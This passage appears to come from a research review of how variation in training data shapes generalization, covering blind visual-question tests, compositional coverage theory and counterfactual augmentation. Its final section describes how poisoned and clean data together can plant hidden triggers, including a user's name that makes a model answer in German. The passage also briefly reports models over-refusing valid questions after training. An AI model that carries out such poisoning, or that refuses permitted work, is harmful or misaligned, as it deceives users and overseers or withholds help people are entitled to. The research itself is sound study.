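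The pairs also serve as a conflict test, because a model that ignores the picture must give the same answer to both photographs. Balanced training made the co-attention model more sensitive to the picture, but the model still gave the same answer for 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9% after training on the original data. The share of pairs where it got both answers right rose from 13.5% to 17.7%.

### Can current models still do without the picture?

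Modern vision-language models can draw on much more knowledge to answer a question than the models of 2016 could. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the pictures or videos, and without mentioning that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. They often described details of pictures they had never received, a behavior the researchers call a mirage.

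Those percentages are ratios of two accuracies, not corrected for lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions that Asadi and colleagues used in a four-option form, GPT-5.1 answered 48% correctly without the pictures and 76% with them, a ratio of 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores reduces the ratio to 45%. The ratio also varies between models. On MicroVQA, which asks about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without the pictures and 69% with them, a ratio of about 46% before any correction for guessing.

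The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its picture, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. With pictures, the models still scored 67% to 73% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so they were clearly using the pictures. They scored only 15% to 23% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, about what random guessing among five options would give. The filter tends to keep questions that are hard or whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so these scores may understate how well the models use pictures, but they do show that success on one benchmark is poor evidence about performance on another.

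Models also succeed much less often without the picture on some questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six smaller open models on questions drawn from 21 existing benchmarks. The models answered 40% to 69% correctly with the pictures and 5% to 9% without them. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't contradict each other. A model may also decline to answer when the picture is missing, which counts as an error even if it could have guessed well. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy without pictures fell on three benchmarks when they told it the picture was missing and asked it to guess.

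Blind tests of MMMU and VSI-Bench suggest that a model can answer without the picture either because it already knows the answer or because it has learned the dataset's patterns. Brown and colleagues found that on MMMU, the benchmark that MMMU-Pro revises, switching to a larger language model improved scores more than adding the pictures did. On VSI-Bench without the video, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

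In an extreme example of learned patterns, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion weights, on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. Although the model had no access to any X-rays, on a held-out test it did better than all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Pairing each question with pictures that have different answers would prevent a model from guessing correctly every time from knowledge or learned patterns, since neither can produce two answers to one question. But this requires new pictures, so benchmark designers often remove guessable questions instead. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules for each question type to remove 54% of the VSI-Bench questions. For a model trained on similar questions, the score without video fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, while the score with video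 fell from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the gap between them widened. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged, which shows that it widened because of which questions were removed, not how many.

### Training a model to notice the wrong picture

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, returned to crossed pairing with current models. They paired each training question with its own picture, a blank one, a wrong one of the same general kind, and a wrong one of another kind. The model was supposed to decline to answer in the last three cases. Their main comparison used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, and varied only which of these examples it trained on. The table shows how often the model answered as if the picture supported the question, and the last column shows how often it wrongly declined when it had the right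 picture.

| Training examples | Blank picture | Wrong picture, same kind | Wrong picture, other kind | Declined with the right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right pictures only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and blank | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right and both kinds of wrong picture | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Right pictures, plus unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0% |

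Training only on the right pictures made the model much worse at noticing when a picture was missing or wrong. Every picture in that training suited its question, so the model never needed to check whether the two matched. Adding blank pictures taught it to decline only when the picture was blank, and adding unanswerable questions about the right picture helped little. The model learned to reject wrong pictures when its training included them, and randomly chosen ones worked about as well as carefully selected ones.

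The improvement held across ten models from several developers, whose overall rates of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. As a side effect, some models often declined valid questions. In one training run, InternVL3-8B declined 44% of them.

Learning to decline is also easier than learning to read the answer from the picture. In this training set, the model should decline when the X-ray is wrong, whereas Goyal and colleagues' second photograph changes the correct answer. A model could therefore check that the picture suits the question and then answer from the question alone. Consistent with this possibility, Ahmed and colleagues' full method barely changed accuracy (56.7% compared with 56.2%) on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the picture.

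### The same fact in different words

Variation that leaves the answer unchanged would not force a model to use a picture to answer a question, but it is useful for factual recall. A person's birthplace doesn't depend on how a biography words it or on what the previous sentence was about, so a model should learn to ignore both and connect the birthplace to the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a unique name and six facts: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and the employer's city. A program chose the first five at random, and the employer determined the sixth. The program then wrote one sentence for each fact, using a template picked from about 50. In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order and the name only in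 the first sentence.

The researchers trained a transformer from scratch to predict the next word of these biographies. They trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as where a person was born, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had read the biographies of these people but had never seen a question about them. To succeed, it had to retrieve facts stored in its weights in response to a new kind of prompt.

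With one fixed biography per person, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly and learn the answers about the first half of the people. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. The model got 33% of the birth dates right. Larger models and more passes through the data didn't help.

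### What the model ties the fact to

In the basic biographies, the birth date and city identify almost every person before the model has to predict the university, so the name adds almost no information. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible birth cities, or about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, and about 99% of the people have a combination that nobody else shares. The model can therefore learn that someone born on a certain day in Princeton went to MIT without connecting MIT to the name. If it does, a question that gives only the name leaves out the details the model needs to recall the university.

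To test whether this had happened, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. They kept the transformer's layers fixed and allowed only a small adjustment to how it represented the input words. They trained a linear probe to predict each fact from the activity at six places in the biography, each just before one of the facts. If a probe can predict the employer before any of the facts have appeared, the model must have linked the employer to the name. If it succeeds only at the place just before the employer, the model probably needs the earlier sentences.

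With one fixed text, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared, when its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The table compares accuracy on questions about held-out people with the accuracy of a probe for the birth city, run just before the first fact in the biography. The probe would be right 2.5% of the time if it always guessed the most common answer.

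| Biographies for each person | Birth city found before any fact | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed text | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| One text, sentences shuffled once | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| One text in five different sentence orders | 58.0% | 70% |
| Five rewordings in the same order | 44.6% | 41% |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 100% | 96.6% |

Rewording alone only partly repaired the shortcut. The same facts still preceded each answer in the same order, so they still identified the person. Rewording also helped much less with facts near the end. With five rewordings, the probe found the employer only 5.5% of the time before any fact had appeared.

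Repeating the full name in every sentence, instead of using "he", "she" or "they", raised the birth-city probe's accuracy from 5.9% to 52.1% with one fixed text, and the employer probe's accuracy from 5.5% to 98.1% with five rewordings. The repeated name adds no information, since the earlier facts still identify the person, but it is easier to use because it is right beside each fact.

A second type of probe gave the model only a person's name, without the biography. Its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the questions, which supports the idea that the link to the name is what matters. In another version of the data, the birth date always came before the birth city, while the order of other sentences varied. The probe for the city then did much better once the date had appeared, so the model had tied the city to the date.

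### Why one shuffle did harm

Shuffling each person's single biography once lowered accuracy from 9.7% to 4.4%. Each person still had only one text, so the model could still rely on whatever happened to come before each fact. The shuffle also removed the one helpful regularity in the basic data, which was that the birth date always followed the name. The probe's accuracy for the birth date before any fact had appeared fell from 100% to 26.1%.

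Several shuffled versions work because, when a fact comes first, the model can use only the name to predict it. In five random orders, a given fact comes first at least once for about 60% of people. Accuracy still reached 96.6% when the five versions also differed in wording, so the model must have generalized its use of the name to facts that had never come first.

The benefit of varied biographies can extend to people whose own biographies don't vary. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and trained the model to answer questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original group, whose biographies were unchanged, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

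Mixing questions into training from the start, instead of adding them afterwards, is another remedy besides rewording. When the researchers did this with questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one fixed biography. The questions give a name and ask for a fact directly, so training on them pushes the model to connect the two while it is still learning to store them.

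### Rewording real documents

Larger language models face a similar problem when developers want to add knowledge from a few documents, such as technical manuals, that state each fact only once. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on rewritten passages helps, using Qwen2.5-7B (about 7 billion weights) and 200 passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia. Before this training, the model answered 31.3% of the questions correctly without seeing the passages. After training on many rephrased versions, it answered 86.9%. With seven types of rewriting, including case studies, discussions and explanations by a teacher, it reached 91.3%, almost the same as when it could read the passages (91.4%).

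The model generated the new versions itself, so the improvement didn't come from a more knowledgeable teacher. But the method required about 4,000 times as much text as the original passages. On longer documents, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, it raised another model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions only from 39.3% to 57.0%, using about 350 times as much text as the originals.

More synthetic text helps less if it is repetitive. Tang and colleagues compared their method with SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write useful training text. SEAL did better at first but levelled off, and reached only 74.2% on SQuAD with the same amount of text. Its output was so repetitive that compression shrank it about 19-fold, compared with about fourfold for the text from the seven prompts. Variety isn't the only thing that matters, however, since generated questions and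 answers were more repetitive than plain rephrasings but led to higher accuracy (89.6%), perhaps because they resembled the test.

Researchers can also vary the words before a fact without writing new text. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) randomly replaced some of the words in a model's input during training but still required it to predict the original next word. A different set of words changed on every pass, so the model could not rely on an exact sequence. With this method, Mistral-7B, another mid-sized model, averaged 27.7% accuracy across four collections of documents, compared with 17.6% with ordinary training and 13.8% with no training. Replacing 15% to 30% of the words worked best.

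A version that hid informative keywords reached only 19.6%, perhaps because it often hid the words the answer should depend on. On descriptions of invented companies, a version that hid random words matched training on ten times as much rephrased text, with about 15% of the computation. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. But the best version averaged 27.7%, so it still failed on most questions. Making random changes takes little computation and can supplement rewording, but it doesn't fully replace it.

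*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) reports the opposite result for rule-based edits, such as swapping in synonyms, in models that learn from both images and text. These edits made the models worse at learning new knowledge, while rewriting that added to the meaning helped. The results may differ because of what the models had to predict. Pulivarthi and colleagues changed only the input and kept the original words as the target, whereas editing the training text can also change the words the model learns to produce.

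## How many combinations must a network see before it handles new ones?

A person's birthplace is the same no matter how a biography is worded, so a few versions of each text can be enough. But when the answer depends on several parts of the input together, each added part multiplies the number of possible combinations. Three symbols that can each take 50 values make 125,000 possible inputs, and four make 6.25 million. Designers can rarely collect them all, so most training sets are sparse and the network has to handle combinations it has never seen.

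More examples of the same combinations do little to help a network handle new ones. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that image models' accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations of familiar features. Adding more images of the familiar combinations was not enough, but adding new combinations to the training data improved accuracy. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that generate images.

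In the best case, two combinations for each feature value are enough. This holds if the network represents each feature as a separate contribution and adds the contributions up, much as in the kernel theory of new combinations. Rules that don't reduce to a sum need a different account of which new combinations the network can handle.

### Fragments that behave alike

The main task in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) has three input symbols and two lookup tables. The first table maps the first two symbols to an intermediate value, and the second maps that value and the third symbol to the answer. The network receives only the inputs and the answers.

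Suppose the training set contains the answers filled in below. Each row is a pair of opening symbols, and each column is a third symbol. The question marks stand for new inputs.

| Opening symbols | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | p | q | r | | | |
| CD | p | q | ? | s | | |
| EF | | | ? | s | t | |
| GH | | | ? | | | u |

Here the first two symbols are the cue and the third is the context. AB and CD have the same answers in contexts 1 and 2. A learner could infer that they are interchangeable and give CD3 the same answer as AB3, "r".

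Chang and colleagues call two fragments of input functionally *k*-equivalent if they share at least *k* contexts in the training set and have the same answer in every context they share. AB and CD are 2-equivalent. CD and EF share only context 4, so they are 1-equivalent.

The substitution graph has a dot for every possible input, including those missing from the training set, and a line between any two inputs that differ only by a swap of *k*-equivalent fragments. The *k*-coverage of a training set consists of every input that a chain of lines connects to a training example.

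With *k* = 1, one line joins CD3 to AB3 and another joins EF3 to CD3. EF3 is therefore covered, with the answer "r", even though EF and AB never share a context. With *k* = 2, the line between EF3 and CD3 disappears, so CD3 stays covered but EF3 does not. GH3 isn't covered for any *k*, because GH appears only with 6 and no other pair appears with 6. A learner that relies on substitution alone can only guess the answer. One-to-one pairing makes the context unnecessary during training, and it also provides no evidence about how a cue would behave in another context.

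### How much evidence is enough?

Chang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on this task, with 50 symbols and random lookup tables so that the model could not rely on arithmetic patterns. For training, they used 70% of the entries in each table, which allowed about 61,000 different inputs. The test inputs combined entries seen in training in new ways.

With 5,000 training examples, every test input was inside the 1-coverage, so an ideal learner that needed only one shared context could have answered them all. The transformer needed more evidence, and even with 10,000 examples its accuracy on a test input depended strongly on the highest *k* at which that input was covered. It soon answered inputs with strong evidence correctly, but it improved much later on those with weak evidence, even in a run of 50,000 epochs. Accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, on inputs that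 required a table entry missing from training. With around 20,000 examples, a third of the possible inputs, the network abruptly began to answer all the new combinations correctly.

The required number of examples grows with the number of symbols, *n*. Chang and colleagues proved that a learner limited to *k*-coverage needs a training set whose size, apart from logarithmic factors, is proportional to

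*n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*)

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from:

1. There are *n*² opening pairs and *n* intermediate values, so about *n* pairs share each value.
2. If the training set has *N* of the *n*³ possible inputs, a given pair appears with a given third symbol with probability *p* = *N*/*n*³. Two pairs therefore share about *np*² contexts.
3. When that average is small, the chance that they share at least *k* contexts is roughly (*np*²)^*k*.
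4. To connect all *n* pairs that have the same intermediate value, each needs about one partner, so this chance has to be about 1/*n*. Solving for *N* gives the formula.

For *k* = 1 the exponent is 2, and for *k* = 2 it is 2.25. With an exponent of 2.25, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the possible inputs by 8 but the required examples by only 4.8. The larger task therefore needs more data but a smaller share of the combinations.

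In the experiments, the exponent was between 2.13 and 2.28 for models with 68 million to 1.5 billion weights, so larger models did not need noticeably less data. A task with three lookups in a row had exponents of 2.50 to 2.61. The agreement with the theory is encouraging, but the test is not very strict because the theory allows any exponent from 2 to 2.5 for two lookups.

Substitution works much less well when one symbol affects the answer in two ways. Suppose the second lookup uses the second symbol again, along with the intermediate value and the third symbol. AB and CD can then have the same intermediate value and still behave differently, because pairs are interchangeable only if they also share a second symbol. The transformer did not fully learn this task in the usual training time, even when trained on 50,000 of the 61,000 possible inputs. After 36,000 epochs it reached 96%, but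 it had formed a separate representation for each second symbol instead of one for each intermediate value.

Training the network to write out the intermediate values before the answer reduced the exponent for three lookups from 2.58 to 1.76. This training also helped when a symbol mattered twice, but did not remove the problem.

### Different instructions with the same result

In that task, the lookup tables stay the same and only the symbols vary. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, varied the instructions instead. Their models had to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters, and the test used function sequences missing from training. A direct model learned to give only the final output, while a step-by-step model also learned to write the output of each function.

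Direct models scored 70% to 100% on new sequences of operations in some splits of the data and almost zero in others. The difference is explained by composition equivalence, where two different sequences turn the same input into the same output. For example, sorting a string and then finding its most frequent letter gives the same result as finding that letter first and then sorting it, because sorting a single letter changes nothing.

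The high scores came from sequences of string operations, such as sorting or keeping only the vowels, especially long ones. They also came from sequences that included a step that does nothing. That step can go anywhere without changing the result, so a random split puts equivalent sequences in both training and test. The zeros came from sequences of random letter-substitution tables without such a step. Each of these sequences has a different overall effect, and direct models got every new one wrong, whether it had two functions or six. They also failed on letter substitutions when the number of functions differed from training, even with the do-nothing step.

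Pruthi and colleagues then varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. For string operations, accuracy rose from 0.4% with no equivalents to 10% when half the test sequences had one, 45% when 70% did and 78% when all did. Models usually needed more than one equivalent. In a version with letter substitutions and one step that does nothing, each sequence had seven equivalent forms, and models had to train on four or five of them before they could handle the rest. Models in the lookup task similarly needed several shared contexts, although here whole programs are equivalent rather than parts of an input.

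The string results depend on counting two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on just 1% of strings. When the threshold was 95%, the direct model scored 84% on test sequences classified as having no equivalent in training. The researchers attribute this to weaker equivalences that the stricter threshold missed. But the sequences they grouped together also tended to end with the same functions, so removing a whole group from training removed those endings too. The zero scores for letter substitutions are clearer evidence because there are no partial matches in that case.

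Performance also depends on module coverage, which is how well the training set represents each function at each position and next to each neighbour. For positions, Pruthi and colleagues measured the mismatch between training and test as

Σ *p*(test) × log [*p*(test) / *p*(training)]

and averaged it over the positions in the sequence. Suppose two functions each come first in half the test sequences, but one comes first in 90% of the training sequences and the other in 10%. The mismatch at that position is 0.74 bits. If one of them never came first in training, the mismatch is infinite. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, in step-by-step models as well as direct ones.

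Step-by-step models otherwise scored almost perfectly on new sequences of a familiar length, including the letter substitutions, because their training showed what each function does by itself. But equivalences seem to have led them to take shortcuts. They often gave the right final answer after writing incorrect intermediate outputs with string operations, but never with letter substitutions.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that equivalences let a model reach the same answer in several ways, so it can learn to do so without working through the steps. This is plausible, but string operations can also hide mistakes. If a model gets a consonant wrong and the next function keeps only the vowels, the mistake disappears, but in a substitution task a wrong letter always carries through to the final answer. The difference between the two tasks therefore probably overstates how often the models took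 shortcuts.

The effect of equivalences on direct answers also appears with real code. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, to predict the outputs of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They chose nine functions with six human-written versions each. Accuracy on these functions rose substantially when training included four of the six versions, but barely improved when it included none. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern.

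### Recovering an entry that training left out

Two papers from 2026 describe networks that seem to do more than substitution allows. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained a two-layer transformer to predict how a row of zeros and ones changes over time. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray withheld one entry by ignoring the network's errors wherever that pattern occurred.

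Suppose the missing entry is 111, whose answer is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (110, 101 and 011) all have the answer 0, so a method that predicts from the most similar examples gets it wrong. Gray proved this for several standard methods. Yet the transformer predicted the missing entry correctly in 47 of 60 runs after 220 epochs, compared with 8 of 80 runs after 50 epochs.

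The network could do this because it predicted four time steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value for 111 at the first step causes wrong values nearby at the second, which training does penalize. Gray showed that two steps contain enough information to determine the missing values, but one step does not. On a related rule with 32 entries, 8 of them missing, all ten runs succeeded when training passed the error back through the four steps, and none succeeded when the network predicted only one step. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, since the missing answers affected later values that the network did train on.

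Substitution can also supply the missing entry. In the seven visible entries, 11 and 00 have the same answer when followed by 0, which makes them 1-equivalent. Replacing 11 with 00 turns 111 into 001, whose answer, 1, is also the correct answer for 111. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the view that transformers only compare new inputs with similar old ones, but weaker evidence that they can go beyond coverage.

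Gray also varied how many of the 32 entries were missing. All ten runs succeeded with 14 missing, and none did with 16. Another rule of the same size still averaged 97% with 24 missing. So no fixed share of combinations works for every rule. Similarly, the variety needed for copying by content depended on the number of triggers.

Seeing nearly every combination doesn't guarantee success either. In a second task, a transformer had to infer which two operators connected a few numbers, then apply the same operators to another number. Each training run included 48 of the 49 operator pairs. On four of the omitted pairs that Gray examined closely, average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, and it fell to between 6% and 33% when training left out the intermediate steps.

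### Hiding the stops along a path

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) uses artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that move between them. In one of these worlds, action C always leads to the same place as A followed by B. The researchers held out 10% of the C moves and tested whether a transformer could infer them.

The network trained on two-move paths in two ways. Next-state training shows every stop, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". Compositional training uses the same paths but leaves the middle stop out of the input, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera".

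| Training method | Connecting A-then-B path included | Connecting path removed |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state | 0% | 0% |
| Compositional | 92% | 50% |

The zeros follow from what each method requires the network to learn. In next-state training, the current state and action determine the next state, so the earlier part of the path adds no information. The network can fit every example without learning that A and B together amount to C. When it got a held-out move wrong, it often gave the state that a different action would have led to. Across several worlds and network designs, such answers made up 64% of the errors after next-state training and 36% after compositional training.

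Substitution can explain the 92%. The network has seen C and A-then-B lead to the same state from hundreds of starting points, so it can swap one for the other and recall a path from training. When that path is removed from training, the network has to combine an A move and a B move that it has seen only separately. A longer chain of swaps might still cover this case, because the starting state followed by A behaves like the state A leads to. Chang and colleagues define coverage only for inputs of a fixed length, so we can't tell from their theory whether the 50% goes beyond coverage.

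The network needed much more evidence than in the lookup task. With connecting paths available, accuracy was 2% when training included 31 of the C moves, 24% with 256 and 93% with 922. Inferences that depended on other inferences were also harder. In a world where the order of two actions made no difference, the network inferred 95% of the moves that followed directly from its training data, 49% of those that required inferring another move first and 15% of those that required a further round of inference. Training on paths of four moves instead of two raised accuracy on the moves that required inferring another first from 49% to 95%.

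When repeating an action three, four or five times always led back to the start, no network inferred the missing moves, even after training on paths long enough to contain the full loop. Accuracy on the link between "parent" and "child" was 99% when each parent had exactly one child, but fell to 63% when each had a 10% chance of a second.

Detkov and Thomson found a similar contrast when they fine-tuned language models on family relations from Wikidata, an online database, after changing the people's names. The models inferred 73% of the held-out grandparents when the training sentences left out the person in between. Naming that person reduced their accuracy to around 1%.

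### Building the missing combinations

Designers who can choose what to record don't need every combination. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) uses instructions with three parts and four possible values for each part, which makes 64 possible tasks. It describes a set of 16 tasks in which every pair of values from different parts appears exactly once. For a given number of training tasks, success on a new task was generally higher when more of its three pairs had appeared in training. The paper notes that longer tasks may also need training on combinations of three or more parts.

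A cheaper option is to make new combinations out of examples that already exist. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, use this to detect images and videos that break a given rule, such as "if there is tableware, there is a bottle". If every training image obeys the rule, a network can be right every time by answering "obeyed" without considering the image. The researchers avoid this with what they call chimera training:

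1. A network converts each image into a list of features. The part that judges the rule normally receives two copies of this list, one for tableware and one for bottles.
2. For a chimera, the first copy comes from an image with tableware and the second from a different image without a bottle.
3. Each copy keeps the label of its own image. Tableware without a bottle breaks the rule, so the correct answer for the combination is "broken".

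A thousand images give almost a million ordered pairs, and no individual image has to break the rule. At test time, both copies again come from the same image.

The scores in the table measure how well each method separated real violations from normal cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Of the datasets with "video" in their description, the first contains simulated collisions and the second contains everyday scenes. "Separate estimates" means detecting each object or event independently and combining the probabilities with a formula.

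| Dataset | Trained without chimeras | Separate estimates | Chimeras, one network | Chimeras, a network for each logical step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (simulated video) | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| OpenImages (photographs) | 0.500 | 0.821 | 0.893 | 0.899 |
| VidOR (everyday video) | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.708 | 0.724 |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so the improvement came from the recombined data rather than from dividing the rule into steps. The networks without chimeras are a weak baseline, since their training contained no violations. The gain over separate estimates was about 0.08 on the first two datasets and 0.23 on the third. On simple still images, where the objects were close to independent, separate estimates already scored 0.9995, which left almost no room for improvement.

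Ascárate and colleagues stress that the method is given the rule and does not discover it. The labels are correct only because a truth table gives the answer for any combination of parts, and many tasks have no such table. For instance, if a designer paired the premise of one example with the hypothesis of another, someone would still have to read both sentences to decide whether they contradict each other.

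## When do added contrasts fail or teach the wrong rule?

Adding a combination of cue and context to a training set rules out only the solutions that get it wrong, whether designers balance a dataset, edit its examples or train a model in many environments. The network can still learn a wrong rule that gives the right answer for that combination, and the added data may even make this more likely.

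### Balancing leaves other correlations

In the SNLI sentence pairs described earlier, the words "cat" and "sleeping" correlate with the label "contradiction". A designer could add or remove examples until each word was equally common under every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, call this a lost battle because too little balancing leaves misleading correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal.

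The letter task shows why balancing has no natural stopping point. When all four pairs are equally common and the answer is yes for AX and BY, each letter appears equally often with yes and no, but the pairs still determine every answer. That is fine if the pairs are the intended rule, but if they are an accident, like the pairs of code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI, balancing single words won't remove them. Balancing the pairs in the letter task as well would mean answering yes to each pair half the time, which would leave nothing to learn.

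Balancing can also remove information a model should learn. Suppose 95% of bananas are yellow and the rest are green, and a green banana is twice as likely as a yellow one to produce a particular blurry photograph. Yellow is still the better guess, with odds of 95 to 10, but a model trained on equal numbers of yellow and green bananas would predict green.

This is a good argument against expecting balance to solve the whole problem, but a weaker one against balancing at all. The balanced visual question answering dataset was far from perfectly balanced, and it still made models more sensitive to the picture. Whether to balance away a correlation depends on whether it will hold where the model is used. Bananas will probably have the same colour there, but correlations that come from the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote SNLI probably won't hold.

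### Edited examples can cover too few features

Designers can edit individual examples instead of balancing a whole dataset. A counterfactual example is a copy of an existing one with just enough changed to alter the right answer. Srikanth and Rudinger used such examples to test models, but the examples can also be used for training.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) found that the edits can cover too few features. Suppose a negative film review reads "I left after twenty minutes. The acting was terrible." The quickest way to make it positive is to change "terrible" to "wonderful". The model learns that "terrible" matters, but the sentence about leaving early now appears under both labels. If that sentence originally occurred in nine negative reviews and one positive one, adding an edited copy of each with the opposite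 label makes it ten of each. A good clue then no longer predicts the label in the training data, and the model learns to ignore it along with everything else the editor left unchanged.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited examples to natural language inference training data improved models' performance on data from other sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples did. The improvement was associated with a greater variety of short word sequences. On examples designed to expose particular weaknesses, the edited data could make models less robust. If an edit takes a crowdworker as long as writing a new example, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data. The paper still recommends edits for testing, and suggests that expert guidance could help them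 target known shortcuts.

To make the edits more varied, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) dropped the requirement to change as little as possible and used a language model to write looser variations of film reviews. A classifier trained with these did better on most out-of-distribution tests than one trained with the crowdworkers' edits, which supports the view that narrow edits were part of the problem. The same classifier did worse on counterfactuals written by people, perhaps because those resembled the crowdworkers' training examples.

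Counterfactual training can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data, as several earlier studies found, but this doesn't always happen. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) added 20,892 automatically made examples to a set of captioned photographs, and accuracy rose on both the original kind of data and other kinds. Removing the examples that human annotators had labelled incorrectly made little difference.

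### Clean data that creates a trigger

Edited examples fail when they teach a network to ignore a useful feature. Contrast can also teach it to use a feature that should have stayed irrelevant. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that bad training data with little effect by itself can produce a backdoor once clean data is added. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature (the trigger).

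Their simplest experiment used a small network that already recognised handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training set also contained the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch and with the right labels. At least two rules fit these examples: "7 if there is a patch" and "7 if the shape is a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4". These two rules disagree on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network classified only 9.8% of those images as 7.

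The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. The network now classified 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, but at most 0.3% of them when the patch was absent. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the 60.5% figure to 6.2%, so the quantity of data doesn't explain the change.

The clean digits ruled out the shape rule, just as adding BX rules out "X" in the letter task, because a 3 without a patch was now labeled 3. The patch rule still fit the data, so the network learned from the contrast to use a context that its designers would want it to ignore.

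Language models behaved similarly. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for requests that mentioned a certain user's name. The lists contained no German, but a model can sometimes pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data written by another model with the same starting weights. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in ordinary lists for other users, a model trained on the mixture answered in German up to 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name, and never otherwise.

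Another experiment needed no such hidden transfer. The bad data consisted of obsolete bird names from a 19th-century book, again with one user's name attached. Adding current bird names for other users raised the share of answers written in a 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9% when the first user's name was present. (A language model did the scoring, and the researchers found it lenient.)

Training on the bad lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German answers, so the extra steps that come with extra data did not cause them. Removing the names from all the examples also eliminated the German answers. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers did too, so the contrast has to involve a similar task.

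Clarke and colleagues offer a regression model as a possible explanation. It divides the credit for the trait between the task and the trigger, which always occur together in the bad data. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger occurs without the task is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of bad examples, *n*_c is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the bad one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to assign credit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. A name is a small part of the input and needs a large weight to have much effect, so *c* is much larger than *a*. As a result, the task gets nearly all the credit by default.

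With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, because the task occurs in them without the trait. Adding any number of unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03. The mathematical model does not explain why one of the two language models learned the German backdoor from bad data alone when there was enough of it.

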